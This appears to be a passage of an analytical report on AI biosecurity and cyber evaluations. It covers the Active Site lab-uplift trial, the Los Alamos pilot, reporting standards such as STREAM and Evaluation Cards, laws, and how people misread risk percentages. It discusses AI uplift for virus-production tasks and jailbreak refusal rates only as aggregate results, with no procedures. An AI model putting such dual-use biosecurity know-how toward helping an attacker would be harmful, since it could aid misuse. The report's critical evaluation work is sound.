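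Together, the five tasks resemble the work of producing a virus, though all the materials were low-risk. Participants had to measure small volumes of liquid, keep human cells alive over several generations (cell culture), assemble pieces of DNA (molecular cloning), produce a harmless virus, and measure the amount of RNA in a sample. Hong and colleagues call the middle three the core tasks. The staff who judged the samples did not know who had used AI.

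| Result | With AI | Internet only | Ratio | P value | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks, everyone | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 | 0.759 | primary endpoint |
| Cell culture, everyone | 53 of 77 (68.8%) | 42 of 76 (55.3%) | 1.25 | 0.059 | planned, secondary |
| Cell culture, regular attenders | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 1.28 | 0.025 | planned, supporting |
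| A typical task, from all five pooled | | | 1.42 | | added afterwards |
| Steps on which the group was ahead | 21 of 22 | 1 of 22 | | | exploratory |

The P value is the probability of a result at least this favourable to AI if AI made no difference. Researchers usually call a result significant if its P value is below 0.05. Depending on the row, AI made novices slightly less successful, probably more successful, significantly more successful or 42% more successful.

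### Four people against five

A trial's primary endpoint is the outcome researchers name in advance as its main result. Here it was success at all three core tasks. Active Site chose it because anyone who fails at even one of them can't make a virus.

Fewer people reached this endpoint with AI than without it, even though the AI group did better at two of the three tasks. The AI group had more successes in cell culture (53 to 42) and virus production (14 to 9), but fewer in cloning (12 to 14). The endpoint requires the same person to succeed at all three tasks, and only 4 of the 14 people with AI who produced the virus also succeeded at cloning, compared with 5 of 9 in the control group.

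If two more people in the AI group had finished, the group's rate would have been 7.8%, higher than the control group's. When Hong and colleagues chose the size of the trial, they assumed that far more people would finish, 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the AI group. Compared with the control group, the AI group did best at cell culture, where it was 14 percentage points ahead, and worst at cloning, where it was 3 points behind. Hong and colleagues had expected AI to help most with cloning, by 27 points, and least with cell culture, by 5.

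The trial found no significant difference, but it couldn't rule out a large effect in either direction. The 95% interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it. Because so few people finished, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success.

The trial can still rule out a very large effect. The interval for the difference between the groups is about −10 to +7 percentage points, which excludes what most forecasters expected. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict the result. The median forecasts were 12% without AI and 27% with it. The 17 virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%, while the superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) forecast 8% and 16%.

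After learning the result, the forecasters lowered their median estimate of the risk of a large human-caused disease outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%. This seems sensible, since the trial found no large effect but couldn't exclude a modest one.

### The 25 people who decide whether cell culture is significant

The cell culture result is significant in Hong and colleagues' per-protocol analysis but not in their full analysis. The per-protocol analysis excludes the 25 people who left early or missed more than four sessions. The totals imply that 2 of the 13 excluded people with AI succeeded at cell culture, as did 2 of the 12 without it. Excluding these people, most of whom failed, raises both groups' success rates and widens the gap from 14 percentage points to 17.

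Both denominators are legitimate. The full analysis estimates what happens when novices in general get access to AI. The per-protocol analysis estimates what happens when they also keep turning up, which is probably closer to the behavior of a determined attacker. But the full analysis takes priority because it preserves the random assignment. If bad advice from AI had driven the weaker participants to quit, the remaining AI users would look better than the control group even though AI had helped nobody. There is no sign of this here, since the numbers excluded from the two groups were similar (13 and 12), so the 17-point gap is probably not misleading.

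The P value of 0.025 is weaker evidence than it looks. Hong and colleagues used a one-sided test, which can detect only a benefit from AI. A two-sided test would give about 0.05, the usual threshold for significance. They also tested four tasks separately without correcting for multiple comparisons. If AI had no effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one P value below 0.05 would be about 19% (1 − 0.95⁴).

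That is the main reason a preregistered endpoint has priority. The paper also covers milestones, speed and number of attempts, and anyone choosing among so many results afterwards can usually find a good one. Researchers who commit to an endpoint before they have data can't choose it for its result. Hong and colleagues did lower the pass mark for virus production after the trial, but before they knew which participants had used AI.

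However, choosing an endpoint early doesn't make it a good one. This one was so difficult that it could barely distinguish a useless model from a moderately helpful one. The secondary results are a reason to think that AI helped somewhat, and to test that in a new trial.

### Twenty-one steps out of 22

The step count is weaker evidence than it looks, because the steps were not independent. The same people went through them in order, and nobody could reach a later step without passing the earlier ones, so a group that gets more people started will tend to stay ahead. Treating each step as an independent coin toss would overstate the evidence, because a group would then come out ahead on at least 21 of 22 only about once in 180,000 trials. Hong and colleagues' model takes the order into account and gives a probability of 81% to 96%, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further.

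The count also depends on how the researchers divided the tasks into steps. Ten people in each group reached a preregistered intermediate milestone for virus production, but that milestone isn't one of the 22 steps. In its summary, Active Site reports that the AI group was ahead on 16 of 17 steps. The three core tasks have 17 steps between them, so Active Site probably left out the other task.

The researchers pooled all five tasks in one statistical model because too few people had completed the hard ones for separate comparisons to be informative. The resulting estimate of 1.42 is for a typical task of this kind, not the whole workflow. Its interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, which is consistent with anything from a modest disadvantage to a substantial benefit. For all three core tasks together, the same model gives 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

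### What happened to the denominators

The control group, which used Google and YouTube, had a 55% success rate, four-fifths of the AI group's 69%. Quantum Zeitgeist's headline, *Llms Show 69% Cell Culture Success for Novices*, gives only the AI group's rate, so a reader could easily think that AI had raised novices' success rate from zero.

Other accounts are imprecise about which participants the result covers. A literature review posted online in 2026 credits AI with a significant improvement in cell culture. The improvement in success rates was significant only among regular attenders. The improvement in speed was significant among all participants, with those using AI succeeding about six days sooner on average (P = 0.02), so the word "significant" is defensible if the writer specifies what improved. The review also states that neither group completed all the core tasks, though nine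 people did. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary on the trial, describes all 153 participants as undergraduates, but the paper reports that 81% were.

Hong and colleagues made the cell culture result easier to misread. They write in their discussion that "LLM access did improve cell culture performance", without repeating which analysis the claim is based on. Readers who skip to the discussion won't see that the improvement in the success rate narrowly missed statistical significance in the analysis that included all participants.

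### Twelve successes, four success rates

Even a correct count of successes can support very different conclusions. SecureBio and RAND reanalysed the cloning task using participants' notebooks and conversations with the models, and Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), who work with SecureBio, reported the results in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*. Twelve people with AI succeeded at cloning, but the success rate depends on which participants are counted as having had a chance to succeed.

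| People with AI who | Number | Share who succeeded (12 people) |
|---|---|---|
| took part in the trial | 77 | 16% |
| requested any materials | 60 | 20% |
| requested the correct ones, according to the original analysis | 56 | 21% |
| used the correct materials and method in their last attempt | 29 | 41% |

Of the 60 people who requested materials, 31 went wrong in planning, before the hands-on work. The original analysis suggested instead that 56 people had the right materials and that most of them then failed at the bench, which would point to a lack of tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing. But many of those 56 had requested several materials, only some of them correct, and then used the wrong ones.

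This changes the likely explanation for the poor cloning result. Choosing the materials was a computer task, and the models often gave bad advice on it. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes. If all 60 people had used the right materials and method, and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 of the 77 people with AI (32%) would have completed the cloning task.

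That is an optimistic estimate. The 29 people who got the plan right may also have been better at laboratory work than the others. The reanalysis has no matching figure for the control group, so the 41% doesn't measure uplift.

### The Los Alamos pilot

A smaller trial shows how much the choice of outcome can matter when groups are tiny. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees who had never worked in a wet lab to carry out a common three-day procedure with bacteria. Five had ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and five had only the internet.

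| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished on the first attempt | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 3.0 |
| Finished within two attempts | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 1.3 |
| Test confirmed the intended product | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1.5 |

"AI triples novices' success in the laboratory" would be an accurate headline for the first row. But if AI made no difference, the AI group would still do at least this well by chance about 26% of the time. Experts also helped participants in both groups who got stuck, so the later results partly measure that help.

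Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that trials of this kind should aim to describe how people use AI rather than to reach statistical significance. Their observations explain things that a success rate can't. In early sessions, a version of ChatGPT that could use voice and video often told people to press a red button on equipment that had none. A written benchmark would not reveal that problem unless somebody had thought to include the machine.

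The pilot's recommendation to choose a task that hardly anyone can complete without AI is less convincing. Such a task leaves room for AI to help, but if it is too hard, almost nobody will complete it with AI either, as happened in the Active Site trial. Measuring intermediate steps, which Romero-Severson and colleagues also recommend, helps with this problem.

No one seems to have published a repeat of the Active Site trial with newer models. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues still described such a repeat as a future study.

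### The screen and the laboratory side by side

In February 2026, the same month as the Active Site paper, Zhang and colleagues published their screen study, which produced the odds ratio of 4.16. According to Scale AI's summary, the study covered ten tasks from the eight sets. For most of the written tests, only two people attempted each question.

| | Screen study | Active Site trial | Los Alamos pilot |
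|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 10 on written questions, 47 mostly on one coding task each | 153 novices | 10 novices |
| Work | questions and coding, up to 13 hours per task | five laboratory tasks over eight weeks | one three-day procedure, two attempts |
| Comparison | several models and the internet against the internet | several models and the internet against the internet | one model and the internet against the internet |
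| Models | mid-2025 | mid-2025 | ChatGPT o1 |
| Measure | accuracy | all three core tasks | finished on first attempt |
| Without AI | about 5% | 6.6% | 20% |
| With AI | about 17% | 5.2% | 60% |
| Ratio of success rates | about 3.5 | 0.79 | 3.0 |

Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, report the main laboratory result correctly and place it beside the 4.16 figure. They infer that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work, but later in their review they warn against comparing such estimates directly.

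One reason for the warning is that the 1.42 for a typical laboratory task is a ratio of success rates, not of odds. It should be compared with 3.5, which is also a ratio of success rates, and the gap is still large. Expressed as an odds ratio, the cell culture result for all participants is about 1.8.

The measures also have different thresholds for success. One correct answer to a virology question earns a point, but a participant in the Active Site trial had to complete three long tasks to count as a success in the main result. If Zhang and colleagues had counted only people who got three hard questions right in succession, their success rates would have been far lower too. We therefore can't tell from the 3.5 and the 0.79 how much of the gap comes from the physical work.

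### Did benchmarks overstate the help, or did the trial understate it?

Both of the larger studies used models from mid-2025, so the age of the models can't explain the gap between their results. This supports the view that tests on a screen overstate how much AI helps in practice. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts write benchmark questions in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or may not notice a wrong answer. Both groups in their trial named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. By the end, people with AI were less confident than before that it helped, and people without it were more confident that it would have.

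Developers of newer benchmarks accept part of this criticism. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), a test of planning for molecular cloning, states that it doesn't directly measure whether models improve results in the laboratory. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (November 2026) describes everyday laboratory work as full of failed experiments and ambiguous images, which existing benchmarks may miss. In the company's new test, AI agents interpret raw data from such work, but the test doesn't measure whether a novice can carry out the experiment.

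But the participants' lack of hands-on skill doesn't explain the pattern of results well. AI seemed to help most with growing cells, which takes careful handling and a trained eye. It gave no advantage in cloning, which began with a problem that a model could in principle have solved on its own. The models' mistakes seem to have mattered at least as much as the participants' lack of skill.

This makes it more likely that the trial understates what AI can do now. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) goes further, arguing that biosecurity professionals risk relying too heavily on people's lack of laboratory experience. Users may also have improved since 2025. In the trial, 40% of those with AI never uploaded a picture for a model to analyse, though it isn't clear that this held them back. Neither the number of pictures uploaded nor the amount of text exchanged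 with the models predicted success at cell culture.

Some conditions made the trial easier than a real attempt. Participants had a laboratory and all the necessary materials, whereas a criminal would have to find and pay for a laboratory without attracting attention. The models' safety filters were also off, and the virus was simpler to produce than influenza. These conditions applied to both groups, so they probably raised both success rates more than they changed the difference between them.

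Parry and colleagues asked the forecasters what a repeat of the trial would find. After seeing the 2025 result, they predicted a median of 7% for people with AI in 2026 and 11% in 2030. These forecasts look low given the cloning mistakes that newer models no longer make. The forecasters may have overcorrected after their first predictions turned out too high.

A co-author of the trial, writing for METR, considers it an open question whether such trials overestimate or underestimate AI's real-world effect. The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. The co-author recommends running such trials about twice a year to check whether benchmarks still predict practical help. The 2025 result is good evidence that benchmarks overstated the help novices got at the time, but without a repeat, it is a poor reason to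 feel reassured about the models of late 2026.

### Are novices the right people to study?

Some critics of the trial argue that experts matter more than novices. Experts can ask precise questions and spot wrong answers, so they should benefit from a better model first. By the time a trial shows large uplift for novices, people with some training may have had it for years. Past attackers also had expertise. Leading members of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons programme had graduate degrees, and US investigators concluded that an army biodefence researcher sent the 2001 anthrax letters.

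The argument for studying novices is that there are so many of them. Suppose that one person in a million would use a biological weapon if they could, in a country of 300 million people with 200,000 biology PhDs. That gives about 300 potential attackers, of whom an average of 0.2 would have a biology PhD. Experts as a group would pose the greater risk only if each were more than about 1,500 times as likely to succeed as a novice. This is possible, because an untrained person's chance of completing a real attack may be close to zero. But even a small increase in that chance would matter, and a trial in which nine people finish can't detect a small increase.

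People between these extremes may gain the most. Chan and colleagues suggest that basic university training in biology could make AI more useful, because people with that training ask better questions and can judge the answers. Half of the participants in the Active Site trial studied biological subjects, but almost none had much laboratory experience. Prior experience didn't noticeably change how much AI helped with cell culture, but the trial is a weak test of that because it excluded anyone with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory work.

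Trials with experts are harder to run because experts differ so much. One solution is to have each expert complete two similar tasks, one with AI and one without, in random order. Each person then serves as their own control, so a skilled virologist in one group can't distort the comparison. Researchers would need two equally difficult tasks and experts willing to spend weeks on both.

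## What current reporting standards and laws ask for

Many misleading figures in this field are correct but lack a detail, such as the number of tasks or the control group's success rate. Since 2025, researchers and government institutes have drawn up lists of the details that evaluators should publish. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States now require safety reports from AI developers, but leave the companies almost entirely free to decide how to present results.

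### STREAM

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities. They consulted 23 experts from governments, AI companies, universities and civil society and settled on 28 criteria in six groups.

| Group | Criteria | Example of what a model report has to state |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | what score would show that the model lacks the capability |
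| Test construction and grading | 9 | how many questions there were and how the model had to answer |
| Elicitation (how evaluators got the best out of the model) | 3 | which safeguards were on |
| Model performance | 3 | the average or best score, with its uncertainty |
| Baseline | 5 | who the human experts were and how long they had |
| Interpretation | 5 | what result would have changed the conclusion |

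Each criterion has a minimum requirement and usually some further details. A report that meets the minimum earns half a point, and one that also gives all or most of the further details earns a full point. For example, the minimum for test size is the number of questions the model answered. If evaluators used only part of a longer test, the further details are the test's full length and how they chose the part. AISI's 60% for self-replication covers 11 of 20 evaluations, with no explanation of how they were chosen, so it would probably earn half a point.

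The token budget is one of the further details, so a report can omit it and still earn half a point, or a full point if it includes most of the others. That would be a serious weakness in a standard for hacking tests, where the budget can determine whether a model succeeds.

McCaslin and colleagues consider a report sufficient for independent scrutiny only if it fully satisfies every STREAM criterion. The information must appear in the model report itself, even if the test's designers have published it elsewhere. But STREAM assesses only the quality of the reporting, so a developer could run a badly flawed test and still meet every criterion, as long as the report gave outsiders enough detail to see the flaws.

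A developer doesn't lose points for leaving out details that could help an attacker or reveal a company's methods, as long as it shares them with an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and that body provides a statement about them for the report. This is sensible for dangerous test questions but works less well for test conditions, because a reader who learns only that an institute found the testing thorough still doesn't know whether the model had one million tokens or 100 million. Almost all the details needed to interpret a percentage, such as the number of runs, are safe to publish.

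### The audit of three model reports

Reed and colleagues compared three model reports from spring 2025 with STREAM. The reports covered OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Reed and colleagues give a total of 23 criteria, probably because some of STREAM's 28 are alternatives. For instance, a test uses either human graders or an automatic grader.

Of the 23 criteria, 16 were at least partly met in at least one of the three reports. This count uses the best reporting on each criterion from any test in any report, much like counting a task as solved if a model solves it at least once. The figures for individual tests are much lower.

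| What was counted | Criteria met | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Best of all three reports, at least partly | 16 of 23 | 70% |
| Best of all three reports, fully | 8 of 23 | 35% |
| o3, test of laboratory protocols, at least partly | 11 of 20 | 55% |
| o3, long-form biological risk questions, at least partly | 8 of 22 | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4, best-reported test, at least partly | 11 of 23 | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, best-reported test, at least partly | 5 of 19 | 26% |

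The low figures for single tests are partly good news, because each company could improve its reporting by copying the others. For example, all three reports included a version of the same virology test. Google gave confidence intervals, and OpenAI and Anthropic gave the expert score, but none gave both.

None of the reports met the other seven criteria. They included no example questions, no full account of elicitation, and no results that would have changed their conclusions. The missing examples matter most for private tests. Anthropic described one as 33 questions on biological weapons, so readers can't tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan a procedure. Reed and colleagues recommend publishing one question with the sensitive parts blacked out, since one question is unlikely to inflate later models' scores.

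The third omission has continued. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic's late-2026 report also doesn't explain what result would have put the model over the next biology threshold. Companies may prefer to weigh all the evidence together, and that judgment is harder to set out in advance. Reed and colleagues accept this and suggest that companies publish a non-binding set of results that would indicate higher risk.

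The audit's three authors also helped write STREAM, and only one of them did the first assessment of Google's report, though all three discussed every judgement and invited the companies to object. The reports they chose were among the most detailed of the time, so the industry average was probably worse, but the companies wrote these reports before STREAM existed.

### What has happened since

The Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares the testing practices of eight developers, including Meta, xAI and three Chinese companies. It covers different questions from STREAM. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, it notes that Anthropic ran its final tests on the released version and did no testing for chemical risks. The comparison therefore can't show whether STREAM scores have improved.

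Nobody appears to have published a second audit against STREAM or a version of the standard for hacking tests, although McCaslin and colleagues expected that extension to be relatively straightforward. Developers do not appear to have publicly committed to following the standard either.

Some evaluators have moved in the same direction. SecureBio, whose staff helped write STREAM, tested an unreleased OpenAI model on its Virology Capabilities Test and reported a score of 52.0% ± 0.3%. It also reported that it ran the full test at least ten times, and that the model refused no questions and outscored every expert who took the test.

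Those are most of the details a reader needs, but the ±0.3% almost certainly covers only the variation between repeated runs. The uncertainty from the choice of questions is √(0.52 × 0.48 / 279), or 3 percentage points, which is about ten times as large. STREAM leaves the choice of uncertainty measure to the evaluator, so either figure would satisfy it.

### Government guidance

Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends reporting a confidence interval that shows how the score might change with a different set of similar questions. If a model gets 83 out of 100 questions right, the 95% interval runs from 74% to 89%, so another model that scores 87% may be no better.

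In the United States, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) also distinguish a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions, in a statistical report for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the agency that houses CAISI. Their method uses models' results on each question to estimate its difficulty. If evaluators published those estimates, readers could see the mix of easy and hard questions without relying on anyone's opinion of what an expert finds hard.

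NIST's main guidance on running tests is AI 800-2, a draft that CAISI released in January 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft as voluntary guidance, mainly for technical staff, on choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. Two public comments on the draft raised problems that also affect dangerous-capability figures. Researchers at Princeton University argued that evaluators should measure reliability as well as accuracy. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) asked NIST to take account of non-technical people who use the results, such as insurers.

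In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science built on the draft in *Best Practice*. The network is a group of government bodies whose ten members include the UK, the US and the EU. *Best Practice* gives the clearest advice on denominators of any of these documents. It says evaluators should state how they combine repeated attempts at a task, whether as an average, a majority result or at least one success. It also suggests that worst-case statistics may suit a risk assessment better than averages.

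Another recommendation makes scores from small suites less precise, though the document doesn't spell this out. Evaluators often adjust their prompts and settings until a model does well, and if they do this on the same tasks they report, the score will be too high. The Network therefore recommends, as a rule of thumb, using 70% to 80% of the tasks for adjustments and the rest for the final score. For a suite of 70 tasks, that would leave between 14 and 21 for the final score. If a model solves about half of them, the error from the choice of tasks rises from 6 percentage points with all 70 to between 11 and 13.

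The bigger problem is that the Network's document covers automatically graded question tests but excludes tests of AI agents, uplift trials, tests of safeguards and the interpretation of results. Nearly all the hacking figures in the news come from tests of agents, and most of the disputed biology figures come from uplift trials. The Network says many of its practices also apply to agents, and it refers readers to other guidance for the rest.

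### Evaluation Cards

All of these documents depend on evaluators to supply the missing details, and evaluators have often ignored earlier forms and checklists. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) instead introduces a public website that collects results from many sources and marks what is missing from each. Its schema (the list of details that should accompany a result) draws on 52 papers and on interviews with evaluators, engineers and policy staff (10 interviews according to the abstract, 12 according to the body of the paper).

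The site traces every score to exactly what it measures. For the claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on MATH, a mathematics test, the site identifies the version of the test, the one section used, and the scoring rule, so a reader can see that the score covers only part of MATH.

Its comparability signal compares reports of the same model on the same measure. If two scores differ by more than 5%, the site flags the difference and lists the settings that differed. The threshold doesn't account for chance, so on a ten-question test a single changed answer would trigger the flag. The signal also needs at least two reports, but 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs have results from only one party.

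Readers can view the same record in two ways. The research view lists missing settings by name. The default summary view, for regulators and other non-specialists, replaces the list with a sentence such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." It also explains what the test measures, who it is for and its main caveat. The people in policy roles who tried the site liked it, but Reuel and colleagues haven't yet tested systematically whether it helps people read scores correctly.

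They applied the system to 101,843 results for 5,816 models. Of the distinct combinations of model, benchmark and measure, 96.5% were reported without at least one of the basic settings needed to repeat the test, and 95.6% without the limit on the length of the model's output. No result from a test of agents included the limits on the run. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported on the same model and benchmark, the outsiders supplied 16.6% of the basic settings on average and the developers supplied none.

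These figures probably overstate how much evaluators leave out. The site takes some of its results from leaderboards, which may omit settings that the original report contains. The typical benchmark had only 10.7% of the recommended documentation, but that figure is probably also too low, because the automatic tool that supplies much of the documentation had produced records for just 211 of the 635 benchmarks. Even when the original report gives the settings, someone who finds the score on a leaderboard that omits them doesn't see them.

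The paper also gives two figures for how often organisations disagree. Among pairings of a model and a benchmark with results from more than one party, 7.2% had scores more than 5% apart. Among 181 groups of results that share a measure and come from several organisations, 51.9% did. The first figure is probably lower because many of those pairings had no shared measure, so their scores couldn't disagree. The second figure, which the paper lists among its headline findings, is therefore the better guide to how often organisations disagree when they measure the same thing.

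### Which standard covers what

The six rows below cover the details that have mattered most in the cyber and biology results. The International Network built on NIST's draft, so its column reflects that draft's approach.

| Detail | STREAM | Evaluation Cards | International Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denominator | number of questions and runs, scoring method | exact benchmark, section and scoring rule | scoring rule, number of attempts and how they are combined |
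| Difficulty mix | only whether the example question is typical | no specific signal | evaluators check that the difficulty suits the purpose |
| Budget | token or time limits, for full credit | output limit, plus run limits for agents | reasoning effort |
| Safeguards | which were on, and any attempts to bypass them | no specific signal | on or off, and why |
| Setting | major differences from real use, for full credit | intended uses and known limitations | relevance to real use, and limitations |
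| Comparison group | expert score, or a reason for leaving it out | no specific signal | human baseline where the purpose calls for one |

None of the three requires a breakdown of scores by difficulty, although changing the mix of tasks can more than double a score. STREAM comes closest, because it requires evaluators to state whether their example question is typical. But readers can't tell from one typical question whether the others are similarly hard or half trivial and half impossible.

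The other large gap is uplift trials, on which STREAM offers only preliminary advice in an appendix, based on interviews with people who have run them. It recommends reporting how researchers recruited participants, what training in AI they had, whether the models' safeguards were on, and how large an effect the trial could have detected. For the statistics, it refers researchers to existing rules from medicine and social science. A company could follow the appendix fully and still publish "4.7 times the odds" without giving either group's success rate.

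Even where a standard covers a detail, the reported figures may come from different settings. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Update* states that the company tests capabilities at maximum reasoning effort and safety at the lowest setting. Each choice makes sense, because maximum effort shows the most the model can do and the lowest setting reflects how most people use it. But a reader who combines the results will pair capabilities at maximum effort with refusal rates at the lowest setting. Someone trying to misuse the model would presumably choose maximum effort, where the refusal rate could be higher or lower than the reported one.

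There is no common measure of how well safeguards work. Axios reports that Anthropic is working with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others on one that would measure how much harm a jailbreak makes possible, not only whether a jailbreak exists.

### What the law requires

Developers can voluntarily sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, the code requires their evaluations to have internal validity (the test measures what it is supposed to), external validity (the results hold outside the test) and reproducibility (other people can repeat the test). A developer could meet all three requirements and still report an odds ratio that most readers would misunderstand. Signatories send their full model reports to the EU's AI Office, but the public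 may see only a summary.

Three American states have passed laws covering the largest AI developers. The details for New York come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and those for Illinois come from the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

| Law | Takes effect | Main duties that bear on testing |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | publish a safety framework, summarise risk assessments and their results for new models, report serious incidents within 15 days |
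| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | have an independent audit every year, starting in 2028 |

None of these laws appears to prescribe how developers present test results. SB 53 comes closest because it requires a summary of the results, but it lets the developer choose the form. One company could report the share of runs that succeeded, another the share of tasks solved at least once, and a third only that its model stayed below a threshold.

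SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they are reasonable and made in good faith. In principle, that could cover an accurate percentage that gives a false impression. Such a case would be hard to win, because a company could point out that governments and newspapers report percentages the same way.

The Illinois audits might improve accuracy more than a rule about format would. An auditor with access to the records of every run could check how many attempts a company made and which ones it left out of its model report. Readers of the report can't check either. How much the public learns will depend on what the auditors examine and publish.

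*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, from the Washington think tank IAPS, explains that the EU Code and two other regulatory frameworks also require developers to report on the risks of models they use internally. It offers a single report format that would satisfy all three. No comparable format seems to exist for capability scores, although the same companies have to satisfy several governments there too.

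Legislators have some reason to leave the format open. The Canadian guidance warns that overly rigid rules could encourage developers to game them. If a law passed in 2024 had named particular hacking tests, it would have been useless by 2026, when the best models had saturated them. But a requirement to state the number of tasks and the token limit would not go out of date in the same way, because both will matter for any test.

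### Classified tests in the United States

The US government is moving some of its testing out of public view. Axios reported in July that federal agencies had until 1 August 2026 to set up a classified process for measuring what the most advanced models can do. Piracy Monitor's *US framework finalized, for testing AI platforms’ ability to run cyber attacks* reports that the government finished the framework around then and that the hacking tests are voluntary.

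Secrecy has advantages for this kind of test. Developers can't train their models on tasks they have never seen, so the scores are harder to inflate. The tasks can also include weaknesses in real systems that would be dangerous to publish. If several companies take part, officials can compare their models on the same tasks under the same conditions, which the public can rarely do.

Classified tests make results harder for outsiders to compare. Suppose a company announces that its new model solved 40% of the government's classified tasks. Without knowing the difficulty mix, the token budget or the number of attempts, outsiders couldn't tell whether that is more or less alarming than the 73% AISI reported for expert-level tasks. A result of "passed" would be even less informative. Because the tests are voluntary, a missing result could mean that the model did worryingly well, that its developer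 didn't take part, or that the government withheld the result.

The published record could also become skewed toward foreign models. CAISI and AISI published their detailed results for the Chinese model Kimi K3. If CAISI keeps publishing results for foreign models but classifies those for American ones, the public will know most about the models that are furthest behind in capability.

Evaluators can keep their tasks secret and still publish other information about a test. NIST started a separate programme in summer 2026 in which developers submit models for testing on data they can't see, with common scoring rules. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance on Blind Test*, NIST warned against reading too much into the early results because the first version contains few tasks. The Canadian guidance recommends that evaluators who withhold a dangerous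 dataset describe how they created and checked it, perhaps with invented examples. The US government could publish the number of classified tasks, their difficulty levels and the token budget without revealing the tasks themselves.

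## What a non-expert needs to see beside the number

STREAM and Evaluation Cards help people who read whole model reports or look up results in a database, but ministers and newspaper readers usually see only one sentence with one number. Medical researchers have spent decades studying how people read such sentences, and much of what they found applies to AI.

### How people read percentages

Even doctors can respond very differently to two descriptions of the same drug. *Presenting the improved possibility for staying well might be better* reports a survey in which general practitioners imagined being a 55-year-old woman deciding whether to take a heart drug. Some read that it would cut her ten-year risk of cardiovascular death by 50%, and 68% (90 of 132) said yes. Others read that it would raise her chance of avoiding such a death from 98% to 99%, and only 18% (25 of 136) said yes. Both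 versions describe a fall from two deaths per 100 people to one. For a man at higher risk, 86% said yes to the first wording and 16% to the second.

These gaps probably overstate the effect of relative figures, because the second wording also switched from describing death to describing survival. A version that said "from 2% to 1%" would have separated the two changes.

AI companies can make the same switch. In OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, the refusal rate rose from 59% to 91.5%. A writer could describe that as an increase of just over half in refusals or a drop of almost four-fifths in successful jailbreaks.

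Relative figures make harms, as well as benefits, look larger. Hembroff, Holmes-Rovner and Wills (2004), in *Treatment decision-making and the form of risk communication*, surveyed 952 adults in Michigan by telephone. At first, 66.8% said they would recommend a drug for a bone disease to a female friend. Fewer said so after hearing that the drug raised the risk of breast cancer, and the drop was significantly greater when the interviewer gave the extra risk as a relative figure.

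It's less clear whether people misunderstand relative figures or just find them impressive. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a guide for writers of patient decision aids, warns that relative figures reduce understanding. But a systematic review summarised in *Comparison between the standard and a new alternative format* found that people understood relative and absolute reductions equally well, though the relative ones seemed larger and persuaded more people. If the review is right, teaching readers what a ratio means won't solve the problem.

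Asking readers which format they like won't solve the problem either. *How Should the Impact of Different Presentations of Treatment Effects*, an online trial with 770 participants, compared six ways of describing the benefit of statins, and 51% preferred the relative figure.

According to *The Effect of Alternative Summary Statistics for Communicating Risk Reduction*, people judged a treatment's effect more accurately when they saw the percentages with and without treatment than when they saw the relative reduction. *A Taxonomy of Non-honesty in Public Health Communication* gives an example from breast cancer screening, where "25% lower risk of death" and "one fewer death per 1,000 women" both describe a fall from four deaths per 1,000 women to three.

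### Three in ten of what?

The same systematic review found that people understand "15 out of 100" better than "15%". Researchers call such counts natural frequencies. One likely advantage of this format is that the writer has to say what the 100 are.

A percentage can leave out what it is a percentage of. A 30% chance of rain could mean rain for 30% of the day, over 30% of the region, or on three of every ten days with the same forecast. Forecasters mean the last of these, but a reader can't tell that from the number alone.

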